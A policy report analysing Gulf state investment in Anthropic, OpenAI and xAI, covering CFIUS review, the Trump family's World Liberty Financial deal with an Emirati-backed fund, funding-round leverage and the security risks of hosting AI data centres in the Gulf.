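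Known investors would still have to file wherever the law requires it, and the programme would not guarantee them approval. But CFIUS would already know who owns them and what ties they have, so it could spend its time on the deal. Sidley doubted whether that benefit would justify the work of applying. In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, Swift and Soh (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, were concerned instead with the rules on who may join and how open the process would be.

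No Gulf fund has been publicly named as a participant, but the pilot is confidential, so one or more could have taken part. Emirati investors are plausible candidates because they file often. Buying ordinary shares in the labs would not help them qualify, because a passive stake that CFIUS cannot review does not count as a filing. The programme would not make such purchases easier either, since they already need no approval. The programme would matter if a fund wanted more than ordinary shares, such as an observer seat at Anthropic or access to SpaceX's engineering.

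### The labs: no public record

The lack of a public record for the labs leaves it unclear whether CFIUS reviewed Gulf investments in them or imposed conditions. The press release for QIA's first investment in Anthropic, in September 2025, listed the fund among the investors. It would have read the same if CFIUS had made QIA give up some information rights, if CFIUS had cleared the deal without conditions, if the parties had decided not to file, or if the stake had been outside the committee's jurisdiction.

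The companies themselves may disclose a filing. Cerebras did so because it was preparing to go public, which requires a company to disclose material risks, and the review could have caused it to lose an investor and its largest customer. A review of a 2 per cent passive stake in Anthropic might not be material, since the worst likely result is that the fund has to sell shares that many others would buy. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so it has not had to judge publicly whether a review is material.

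However, outsiders can infer something about the most severe outcomes from the lack of public reports. A forced sale is hard to hide, as the Rain case showed, and so is a review that delays a listing. MGX was still buying Anthropic shares in November 2026, which it could hardly have done if CFIUS had ordered it to divest. The Intercept was looking for reasons to criticise that investment and reported no government review. A prohibition therefore looks very unlikely, but outsiders cannot tell whether CFIUS quietly cleared the deal or nobody filed it for review.

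By law, party leaders in Congress and the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees can request a confidential briefing on a case that CFIUS has finished. They cannot publish what they learn, so a lawmaker who knew that CFIUS had reviewed MGX's stake could not say so publicly.

### World Liberty Financial

The most serious doubts about Washington's independence from Gulf investors come from World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of MGX, agreed to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the purchase a year later. The company confirmed this to Weiss (2026), who reported it in *How a ‘spy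 sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*.

The price valued World Liberty at just over $1 billion. Of the first payment, $187 million went to Trump family companies and at least $31 million to Witkoff family companies, according to Jaramillo's *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*. Two MGX directors who also work for G42, Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board, so people who oversee Abu Dhabi's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have also helped oversee a company owned largely by the President's family.

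MGX became directly involved a few months later, in 2025, when it invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty issues. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, in this case one dollar. The issuer keeps the dollars it receives, usually invests them in safe assets such as government debt, and earns the interest, so World Liberty earned more the longer Binance held the tokens.

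The deal raised the total value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. They cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 per cent return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. MGX got a stake in Binance in return for the $2 billion, but it could have paid in ordinary dollars, which would not have brought the President's family that income.

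The financial relationship has since grown. In August 2026, The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheikh Tahnoon and other investors also owned 49 per cent of the holding company for a bank that World Liberty wants to open. A federal banking regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

#### What Congress has asked

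Democrats in Congress began asking questions within days of the first report. Ro Khanna, a senior House Democrat, demanded World Liberty's records, according to The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* (2026). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether CFIUS had received a filing or reviewed the purchase. Their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, said CFIUS did not appear even to have known of the deal. Gregory Meeks and 40 other House Democrats also asked Bessent to investigate, according to *Rep. Gregory W. Meeks Leads Probe into Trump Family's $500 Million Deal* (2026), published by Meeks's office.

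CFIUS could very probably have reviewed the purchase, because a 49 per cent stake with two of five board seats is far more than a passive investment. It is less clear whether the parties had to file, which would depend on how much sensitive personal data World Liberty held and whether the buyer belonged to the Emirati state or to Sheikh Tahnoon personally.

In June 2026 the senior Democrats on four Senate committees and an investigations subcommittee asked their Republican chairmen for hearings, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Republicans controlled the committees, so the Democrats could not call hearings themselves. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, as *State of WLFI*, a newsletter critical of the company, noted (WLFireside, 2026), and they will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

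#### How the White House and the companies have replied

The White House denies any conflict of interest. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children. Trump has said he did not know about the purchase when it was signed, according to The Defiant. White House counsel David Warrington said Witkoff had sold his interest in World Liberty and took no part in official matters that could affect his finances.

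World Liberty called it "100% false" that the purchase had anything to do with the administration's decisions on AI chips. It said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the deal and that the company would now be worth well over what the Emiratis paid. G42 did not immediately respond to Weiss's request for comment.

These replies do not resolve the main problem, which is the conflict of interest. A trust run by the President's children does not stop him from benefiting when a foreign official pays their company, and he can learn who the investor is even if he did not know on the day of the deal. But a conflict of interest does not prove bribery. *New York Times* reporters who investigated the stablecoin and chip deals found no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other, according to BeInCrypto's *Senator Warren Comments on Trump's Crypto and AI Backroom Deals*.

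The Senate Banking Democrats make the broadest case for a connection, in a report that lists ten decisions that benefited the UAE after the purchase. These include the Cerebras clearance, the fast track for investors, an arms sale, approvals for AI chips and the transfer of 15 per cent of TikTok's American business to MGX. The list is weaker evidence than it appears. The Cerebras review began under President Biden, and G42 had given up its voting rights before Trump took office. Trump ordered the fast track in February 2025, before the stablecoin deal, although the UAE had reportedly lobbied for a fast track. When the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in November 2025, it also approved sales to a Saudi company, even though no Saudi investor is known to own part of World Liberty.

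The report also oversimplifies by describing MGX as a company that Sheikh Tahnoon owns. But its central complaint rests on the facts that a foreign security chief paid hundreds of millions of dollars to the families of the President and his envoy while his government was asking for favours, and that the public learned of this only because of a leak. The complaint doesn't depend on proving that any one decision was bought.

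### Has the review process bent to diplomacy?

Two explanations fit parts of this history. One is that CFIUS has most of its effect before anyone files, because lawyers know which rights bring a deal under review and leave them out. The committee then rarely has to block anything. The other explanation is that the legal process matters less than whether the White House wants good relations with the investor's government.

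If diplomacy decided the outcomes, investors from friendly governments should have done well and those from unfriendly ones badly, whatever the terms. The cases do not follow that pattern consistently:

| Case | Relations at the time | Known change by the investor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai Ports World, 2006 | Close | Security assurances | CFIUS cleared it, but Congress forced a sale |
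| Twitter, 2022 | Strained with Saudi Arabia | None | Saudi investors kept their shares |
| Rain AI, 2023 | Improving with Saudi Arabia | None | Saudi fund reportedly had to sell |
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Close | G42 cut off Huawei | Investment went ahead |
| Cerebras, 2025 | Close, with Trump seeking Gulf investment | G42 gave up votes | CFIUS cleared it |

The two Saudi cases do not fit the diplomatic explanation. In October 2022 President Biden was threatening Saudi Arabia with "consequences" for cutting oil production, but the Saudi investors kept their Twitter shares. A year later he wanted Saudi Arabia to recognise Israel, but his administration reportedly made an Aramco fund give up its stake in the chip company Rain. The decisions make more sense as judgements about technology, because advanced chips were a more obvious security risk than a social network.

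The Emirati cases of 2024 and 2025 fit both explanations. G42 made real concessions and had a friendly government behind it. The Cerebras clearance came ten weeks into Trump's term, soon enough to look political, but the review had already gone on long enough to be near its end.

No Gulf fund has an announced board or observer seat at any of the three labs, which seems to support the first explanation. But the labs had other reasons not to grant one. Anthropic gave Amazon and Google non-voting shares even though both are American, and Musk gives hardly anyone a say at SpaceX. Fear of CFIUS may have reinforced a choice the founders would have made anyway.

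The purchase of World Liberty is potentially the best evidence for the second explanation. If Sheikh Tahnoon's vehicle bought 49 per cent of an American financial company without filing, and CFIUS took no action after the newspapers reported it, the committee's restraint would be hard to explain by the terms of the deal. Bessent's answers to Warren and Kim would help settle this, which is one reason the Democrats' new subpoena power matters. In late November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported renewed scrutiny of the purchase's timing and of the chip approvals that followed.

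For the labs, the risk comes mostly from future deals. If MGX asked Anthropic for an observer seat or technical briefings, the committee would have to decide how far to trust Sheikh Tahnoon. The committee's chairman serves a president whose family does business with the sheikh, and that president would decide any case the committee could not settle.

The same discretion could also hurt a lab that the White House dislikes. Anthropic has had a public dispute with the Pentagon, and an administration that wanted to pressure the company could review its Gulf investors much more strictly than the same investors in OpenAI or SpaceX. Outsiders might never learn that CFIUS had treated the labs differently.

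## Can the promise of future money influence a lab without votes?

An investor with hardly any votes can still influence a lab that expects to need its money again. To avoid offending the investor, managers may drop a plan or soften a statement before anyone complains. The strength of this influence depends on how much cash the lab has and how many others would invest instead. By late 2026 Anthropic had so much cash and so many willing investors that a Gulf fund could hardly pressure it by staying out of a round. OpenAI was more exposed to such pressure, because investors from the UAE were reportedly the largest backers of its latest round.

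### What Amodei told his staff

Dario Amodei described this kind of influence in the memo that *WIRED* obtained, a Slack message to Anthropic's staff announcing that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He admitted that the investments would enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside", but he did not think a company could run on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

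Amodei wanted what he called a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment". He distinguished selling shares to an authoritarian government from giving it part of the AI supply chain, such as the data centres where labs train models. He still opposed large training sites in the Gulf because he thought a government could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

He conceded that the implied promise of money in later rounds would give the investors "soft power" by making it a bit harder to refuse their other requests. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. He planned to find out how much the company could raise without such concessions, which he guessed was still many billions of dollars, and to hold firm if the investors asked for them.

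Finally, Amodei argued that it was not hypocritical to support a ban on big Gulf data centres for everyone and then, once that had failed, reluctantly do some of what rivals did. Anthropic had wanted the US government to block the data centres because it feared that companies would otherwise compete to form ever closer ties with the region. The government had not done so, and rivals had gone ahead.

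### Does restraint by one company achieve anything?

Anthropic could not have kept Gulf states out of frontier AI by refusing their money, because MGX already owned part of OpenAI and several Gulf investors had bought into xAI. If the aim was to stop autocrats from profiting from AI, Amodei was right that one company's refusal would achieve little.

But soft power over Anthropic is a separate harm, which the company could have avoided whatever OpenAI did. A lab without Gulf investors might have been more valuable to the public once its rivals had them, because at least one leading company would have had no reason to worry about what Abu Dhabi thought.

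Amodei's argument also depends on how much refusing the money would have hurt Anthropic, which in hindsight he probably overestimated. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz. If MGX split its purchases equally between the two private rounds of 2026, it provided about $11 billion, or 8 per cent of that total. QIA's contribution is unknown, but other investors would probably have replaced most of the money from both funds.

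Amodei could not have known this in July 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion a year later, according to InterCapital, a financial firm. It reached $81 billion in October 2026. A chief executive who expected slower growth had good reason to worry about running short of capital.

More seriously, the same reasoning could justify further concessions. If a lab has reason to accept Gulf money because a rival does, it also has reason to train models in Abu Dhabi if a rival does that. A lab can keep refusing only if it has a reason that does not depend on its competitors. Amodei had one, since he thought shares gave a government profits while data centres could give it the technology itself. But he was relying on that distinction to help him resist the same competitive pressure that had just changed his mind about the money.

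### How the leverage works

An investor can influence a lab through the prospect of future funding without making a threat. A lab that spends more than it earns has to sell shares again, often within a year. An investor that joined the last round normally has no duty to join the next one, so it can decline without breaking a contract or giving a reason. The lab's managers know this, so they consider the next round when weighing a decision the investor would dislike, and they may change the decision even if the investor has asked for nothing.

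Talks about new funding can begin soon after a round closes. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025) reports that Amodei met MGX's chief executive to discuss funding in October 2025, barely a month after Anthropic closed a $13 billion round.

A simple condition describes when giving way makes financial sense:

C < p × L

C is what the concession costs the lab, including any lost customers or staff. L is what the lab would lose if it had to replace the investor's money. The third term, p, is how much more likely the investor is to stay out if the lab does not make the concession.

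Suppose an investor is considering whether to put $5 billion into each of two imaginary labs:

| | Cash-short lab | Cash-rich lab |
|---|---|---|
| Money sought | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Valuation before the round | $200 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Price cut needed to replace the investor | 10% | 0.1% |
| Cost of the price cut to existing owners | $2 billion | About $75 million |
| Cost of delay | $1 billion | None |
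| Total loss (L) | $3 billion | About $75 million |
| Added chance of refusal (p) | 20% | 20% |
| Most that a concession can cost and still pay | $600 million | About $15 million |

At full price, the cash-short lab sells 9.1 per cent of itself to raise $20 billion. After the price cut it has to sell 10 per cent, and the extra 0.9 per cent of a $220 billion company is worth $2 billion. It also loses $1 billion because it gets its chips late.

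Wealth protects a lab much better against expensive requests than against cheap ones. If the investor wants a change that would cost either lab $100 million, only the cash-short lab gains by agreeing. If the change would cost $5 million, both do. Leaving a passage about Emirati surveillance out of a public report might cost a lab almost nothing, since the people who suffer from the surveillance are not its shareholders.

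A plan to refuse concessions can work in two ways. Managers can treat some concessions as unacceptable at any price, which makes C too large for the condition to hold. They can also become known for refusing, which lowers p because the investor stops making its money depend on such concessions. Giving in raises p because the investor learns to ask again.

An investor that skips a funding round to put pressure on a lab may also miss a large gain. MGX, for example, made a paper profit of about $20 billion on Anthropic. So the chance that an investor stays out is probably low when a lab is doing well, and higher when the investor already doubts that the shares are worth the price.

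### How much do the labs need Gulf money?

The known figures suggest that Gulf investors usually provide a small part of a large round, with OpenAI's latest as the likely exception:

| Round | Gulf contribution | Other sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, early 2026, $20 billion | Humain 15%, plus unknown sums from MGX and QIA | Not fully disclosed |
| Anthropic, February 2026, $30 billion | MGX less than a quarter, QIA unknown | Dozens of investors |
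| OpenAI, March 2026, $122 billion | MGX less than 10% | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, $110 billion |
| Anthropic, May 2026, $65 billion | Unknown | Four American firms led the round |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026, $11 billion reported so far | UAE group expected to be the largest investor | SoftBank and Coatue, hundreds of millions each |
| Anthropic's listing, November 2026, $93.5 billion | Unknown | Orders for six to seven times the shares first offered |

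The February limit for MGX follows from the $20 billion gain it reported in November.

#### Anthropic

Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before its listing and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The listing and the private share sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That gives the company roughly $250 billion.

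It also had far more willing investors than it needed. A week before trading began, orders came to about six times the shares on offer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). A few days later, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*, put the figure at nearly seven times. With a planned sale of $64.4 billion, six times the supply is about $390 billion in orders. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order, but even a third of those orders would have covered the planned sale twice.

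Bankers told prospective buyers that Anthropic would give priority to existing backers and that some others would get fewer shares than they expected. If MGX benefited from that policy when it bought shares in the listing, the fund needed the lab's goodwill, not the reverse.

The companies that sell Anthropic chips and computing power are also ready to finance it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as the buyers in the private sale. InterCapital reported that Amazon had committed another $25 billion in April. These companies could put much more pressure on Anthropic than MGX could, because the lab needs their products as well as their money.

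Anthropic could still run short of cash. It has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), and the $250 billion would cover little more than a quarter of that. Revenue has to pay for most of the rest over several years. If growth slowed sharply while those bills came due, a Gulf fund willing to invest $10 billion in a bad market would matter much more than it did in November 2026.

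#### OpenAI

OpenAI looks more like a lab short of cash, though it is far from desperate. It told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), relaying a CNBC report. Fortune (2026) cited reports in June that OpenAI's finances were weaker than Anthropic's.

In early October OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from UAE funds and the asset manager BlackRock at a price it had set itself, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. It did not get that price. OpenAI lowered its target valuation from up to $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion and cut the round to at most $20 billion in two parts, according to 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*. According to the same report, a UAE group that includes MGX was expected to invest billions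 of dollars, more than any other investor. By 6 November OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. If the UAE group provided $4 billion of that, its share was more than a third.

The lower price suggests that investors had some bargaining power and used it to get cheaper shares, though a weaker market for AI companies may explain part of the cut. There is also evidence that OpenAI could have managed without the round. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, CNBC reported that investors had approached the company in September with a proposal, and people close to the deal called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing.

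If the UAE group had withdrawn and OpenAI had raised the same $11 billion by selling shares 5 per cent more cheaply, existing owners would have lost about $570 million. Under the condition above, if denying a concession raised the chance of withdrawal by 20 percentage points, granting it would have been worthwhile only if it cost less than about $115 million. These sums are small for a company worth more than $1 trillion, because the round sold less than 1 per cent of it. If the round had publicly failed shortly before a listing, the cost could have been much higher.

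OpenAI was negotiating for more computing power from the UAE at the same time, CNBC reported. If its counterparts in both negotiations answer to the same ruling family, OpenAI has to consider how a refusal in one might affect the other.

#### SpaceX

SpaceX raised $86.2 billion in its listing, so xAI no longer depends on private rounds. Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity until May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors. Humain's $3 billion investment equals less than two and a half months of that rent. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX probably has more to lose by upsetting its rival Anthropic than by upsetting Humain.

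### Does a stock market listing end the leverage?

A public listing removes most of this influence. A listed lab can sell new shares to thousands of buyers at a public price, so the absence of one fund makes little difference. The fund could instead threaten to sell its existing shares. If MGX sold its whole stake in Anthropic quickly, the price would probably fall for a while, but MGX would lose money by selling as it fell.

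Some of the leverage may move to the companies that build data centres and buy chips for the labs, because they borrow heavily. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that if this financing became scarce or expensive, the capacity Anthropic had ordered could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all. In one case, a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors.

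Bonds give lenders little political influence if many investors hold them, because the lenders have already handed over the money and each holds only a small part of the debt. A Gulf fund would have more influence as the main owner of a data centre company, or as one of the few lenders willing to refinance a project in a crisis. Varghese reported that MGX and its partners already own Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and have committed another $5 billion to expand it. Neither AsiaOne nor capefearadvisors names a Gulf lender behind Anthropic's chips.

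### Investing in three rivals

MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make it easier for the fund to refuse any one of them. If it skips a funding round at one lab, it can put the money into a competitor and still profit from the growth of AI. The lab it refused then has less money to compete with a better-funded rival.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted money at almost the same time. OpenAI was seeking commitments before Anthropic's expected listing, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: SoftBank, MGX Discuss Joining OpenAI's $30 Billion Round* (2026). An investor that both labs hope to attract can tell one what the other has already agreed to do, or let it guess. This is close to the competition for Gulf favour that Amodei described in 2025.

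But the same holdings give MGX a reason not to damage any of the labs. If its Anthropic stake is worth about $25 billion, a dispute that reduced the lab's value by 2 per cent would cost MGX $500 million. It could recover some of that, though probably not all, if customers moved to OpenAI. MGX does best when all three companies grow, so it would probably reserve serious pressure for something Abu Dhabi cared about more than profit.

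### Did the Iran war make Gulf money less reliable?

The 2026 war with Iran does not seem to have reduced Gulf investment in the labs. Western officials and investors feared it would, but a Fortune headline that Hancock linked to in June said the opposite had happened. QIA bought more Anthropic shares in the $65 billion round in May, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX's first fund closed above target in mid-year, and MGX was still buying in November.

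A longer war could have a different result. Qatar ships its liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran can threaten. If those exports stopped, Qatar's government might need QIA's money at home. Abu Dhabi can send much of its oil by pipeline to a port outside the strait. MGX also has commitments from foreign investors, who would still owe it that money if the emirate's income fell.

Investors would also have less influence if their money became less reliable. A lab has little reason to make a concession to secure next year's investment if it thinks a war might prevent that investment anyway.

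### Has any lab changed its behaviour?

There appears to be no public evidence that a lab changed a model, a safety rule or a public position because a Gulf investor wanted it to. This is only moderately reassuring, because the easiest concession a lab can make is to withhold criticism, and outsiders rarely learn when an executive has decided to do so.

The clearest product change is at OpenAI. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government that would reflect the country's language, political outlook and limits on speech. One source said the UAE wanted the chatbot's political line to be consistent with the monarchy's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available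 in the country, but OpenAI would adapt it to local law and tell users when content broke the rules.

The customer relationship is enough to explain the change. OpenAI and G42 had been partners since October 2023, a year before MGX's first known investment, and a government that pays for a customised product can ask for these features without owning a share. The timing still looks suspicious, since the report appeared in February 2026 and MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs along with G42, co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March. The investment might have made OpenAI more willing to agree, and one way to find out would be to check whether it offers similar political tailoring to governments that haven't invested in it.

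OpenAI's public language about the UAE is weaker evidence. *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI's May 2025 announcement of a data centre project in Abu Dhabi, described the company's programme for national governments as "rooted in democratic values". The phrase is odd for a project in an absolute monarchy, and MGX had been a shareholder in OpenAI for seven months. However, the phrase referred to the whole programme, and OpenAI had developed the project with the US government, which wanted it to succeed.

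Anthropic's main policy change came before any Gulf fund joined one of its rounds. It dropped its objection to Gulf money because it wanted the money, not to please an existing investor. Since then it has kept at least some of its earlier position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, four months after QIA invested, Amodei still listed undemocratic countries with large data centres as a risk because their governments could seize the sites, although he considered China a greater danger. The agreements Anthropic filed for its listing also show no special deal with a Gulf fund, which fits its plan to accept only a financial investment.

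Anthropic has also refused a more powerful partner. In early 2026, it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk after negotiations failed. Anthropic accepted the loss of military business and fought the designation in court. A company willing to do that would probably refuse a blunt demand from MGX. But the Pentagon dispute was public, and many of Anthropic's employees supported its position. A Gulf investor could make a small request in private, and few employees would ever hear about it.

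## Do data centres in the Gulf give more leverage than shares?

A government hosting a lab's computers could put more pressure on the lab than a Gulf shareholder can, because it could switch them off. This is mostly a future risk. By September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease at its planned site in Abu Dhabi, and Humain's recent projects come in much smaller blocks than the data centre it promised xAI. Gulf governments have got more from the US government, which now lets the UAE's government buy the most advanced AI chips without a licence.

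### Shares and computers from the same partners

Companies usually describe a data centre's size by the power it can use. Humain's latest order from the American chipmaker Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would power about 320,000 chips.

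Gulf investors began to combine shares with computing capacity in January 2025, when OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States. MGX, which had first bought OpenAI shares three months earlier, was one of Stargate's four initial funders. This gave it a financial interest in OpenAI's computers, but not possession of them. At a Stargate site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The site is also under American law, so MGX's position there is much like that of any other investor.

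In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati side provides the land, buildings and power. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus, to be built by a consortium led by G42, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, is meant for OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" with the UAE.

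Humain and Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI in Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Three months later Humain bought $3 billion of xAI shares, so the state-backed company planned to be both xAI's landlord and its shareholder.

| Project | Planned size | Latest known state | Owners and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, United States | About 10 GW | Some capacity running, more under construction | Varies by site |
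| Stargate UAE | 1 GW of a 5 GW campus | First 200 MW due by the end of 2026 | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle are meant to operate |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025, no confirmed opening | Humain builds; xAI is the customer |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction | Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt |

The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are close to their deadline. On 17 November, a company press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described them as due this year.

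Humain's plans are also far ahead of its construction. It plans more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Work has begun on the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, but the part for chips covers only about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia order, 50 are for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That customer could equally be xAI or a cloud company.

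OpenAI has kept expanding its dealings with Abu Dhabi even without a lease. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that by early November 2026 the company had signed agreements there on energy, investment and government use of AI, and that regional funds were discussing its new funding round. No public evidence shows that any of these deals was a condition of another.

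### What a host state can do

#### Order a shutdown

The UAE could stop work at Stargate UAE with a formal order or with a call to G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. OpenAI's main protection would be spare computing capacity elsewhere, but this is expensive, and a lab short of chips has little of it.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI would lose about $5 billion in revenue if it lost a full gigawatt of computing for six months and could not move the work. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and by the end of that year its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. The $5 billion loss is nearly nine times the $570 million that OpenAI's owners might have lost if the UAE group had pulled out of the autumn funding round. Losing only the first 200 megawatts for six months would cost about $1 billion.

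These figures are upper limits, because revenue is not profit and OpenAI would move its most valuable work elsewhere first. Still, they suggest that once OpenAI relied on a large site, it would give Abu Dhabi several times as much leverage as taking part in a funding round.

A shutdown would also seriously harm Abu Dhabi. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to make AI services an Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Foreign customers would be unlikely to rely on a campus that had shut down over a political dispute.

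#### Control power and permits

At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). No tenant could replace that supply on its own. Backup generators can cover an outage, but running them for months takes fuel, which the state also controls.

The Saudi state is paying for the power connection first. The larger of Humain's two loans, up to $373 million, funds substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt, forty times the capacity that the chip loan covers. Nexithon Technologies argues that whoever controls the connection will set the terms for everyone who needs it.

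A state can also apply pressure through electricity supply and permits, which is more discreet than ordering a shutdown. If a permit for the next building arrives six months late, or the grid operator cuts supply during a summer peak, the tenant may never know whether the cause was political or routine. A contract can set penalties for late delivery, but managers may still wonder what would speed things up.

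#### Compel the staff

Labs can reduce the risk from local employees by having Americans run the sensitive systems, preferably from the United States. But someone still has to replace broken parts on site, and foreigners who live in the UAE are subject to its police and courts. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying, which he denied. The president pardoned him within a week, after protests from Britain, a close ally.

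American employees will not necessarily put American interests first either. In 2021 three former members of US intelligence or the military agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to settle charges that they had provided hacking services to the UAE's government without the required licences. They had gone to work there for better pay. A lab can vet its own staff, but it has less control over contractors who maintain the cooling, the network or the locks.

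#### Reach the hardware

A data centre needs a model's weights in the memory of its chips to answer customers' questions. A host that copied the weights could run the model without the lab's safety monitoring, whereas threatening to cut the power would give it only influence over the lab.

The usual protection is to encrypt the weights. The lab releases the key only after a remote check confirms that the chip is running in a protected mode, so someone who steals a disk gets nothing useful. The weak point is that the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. They also used it to undermine the remote check for Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, and a host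 state is better placed than anyone to arrange that.

Labs can add cameras, seals and alarms that staff in the United States monitor. These make a theft harder to hide but can't stop soldiers from entering the building. The lab could wipe the machines remotely if it noticed the intrusion in time.

A lab can also keep its training methods, training data and unreleased models out of the Gulf by using sites there only to serve finished models. This addresses much of the objection to Gulf training clusters in Amodei's memo. But a finished model is still valuable, and customers in the Gulf will want the newest one. The lab would also have to keep to this limit when training capacity runs short at home.

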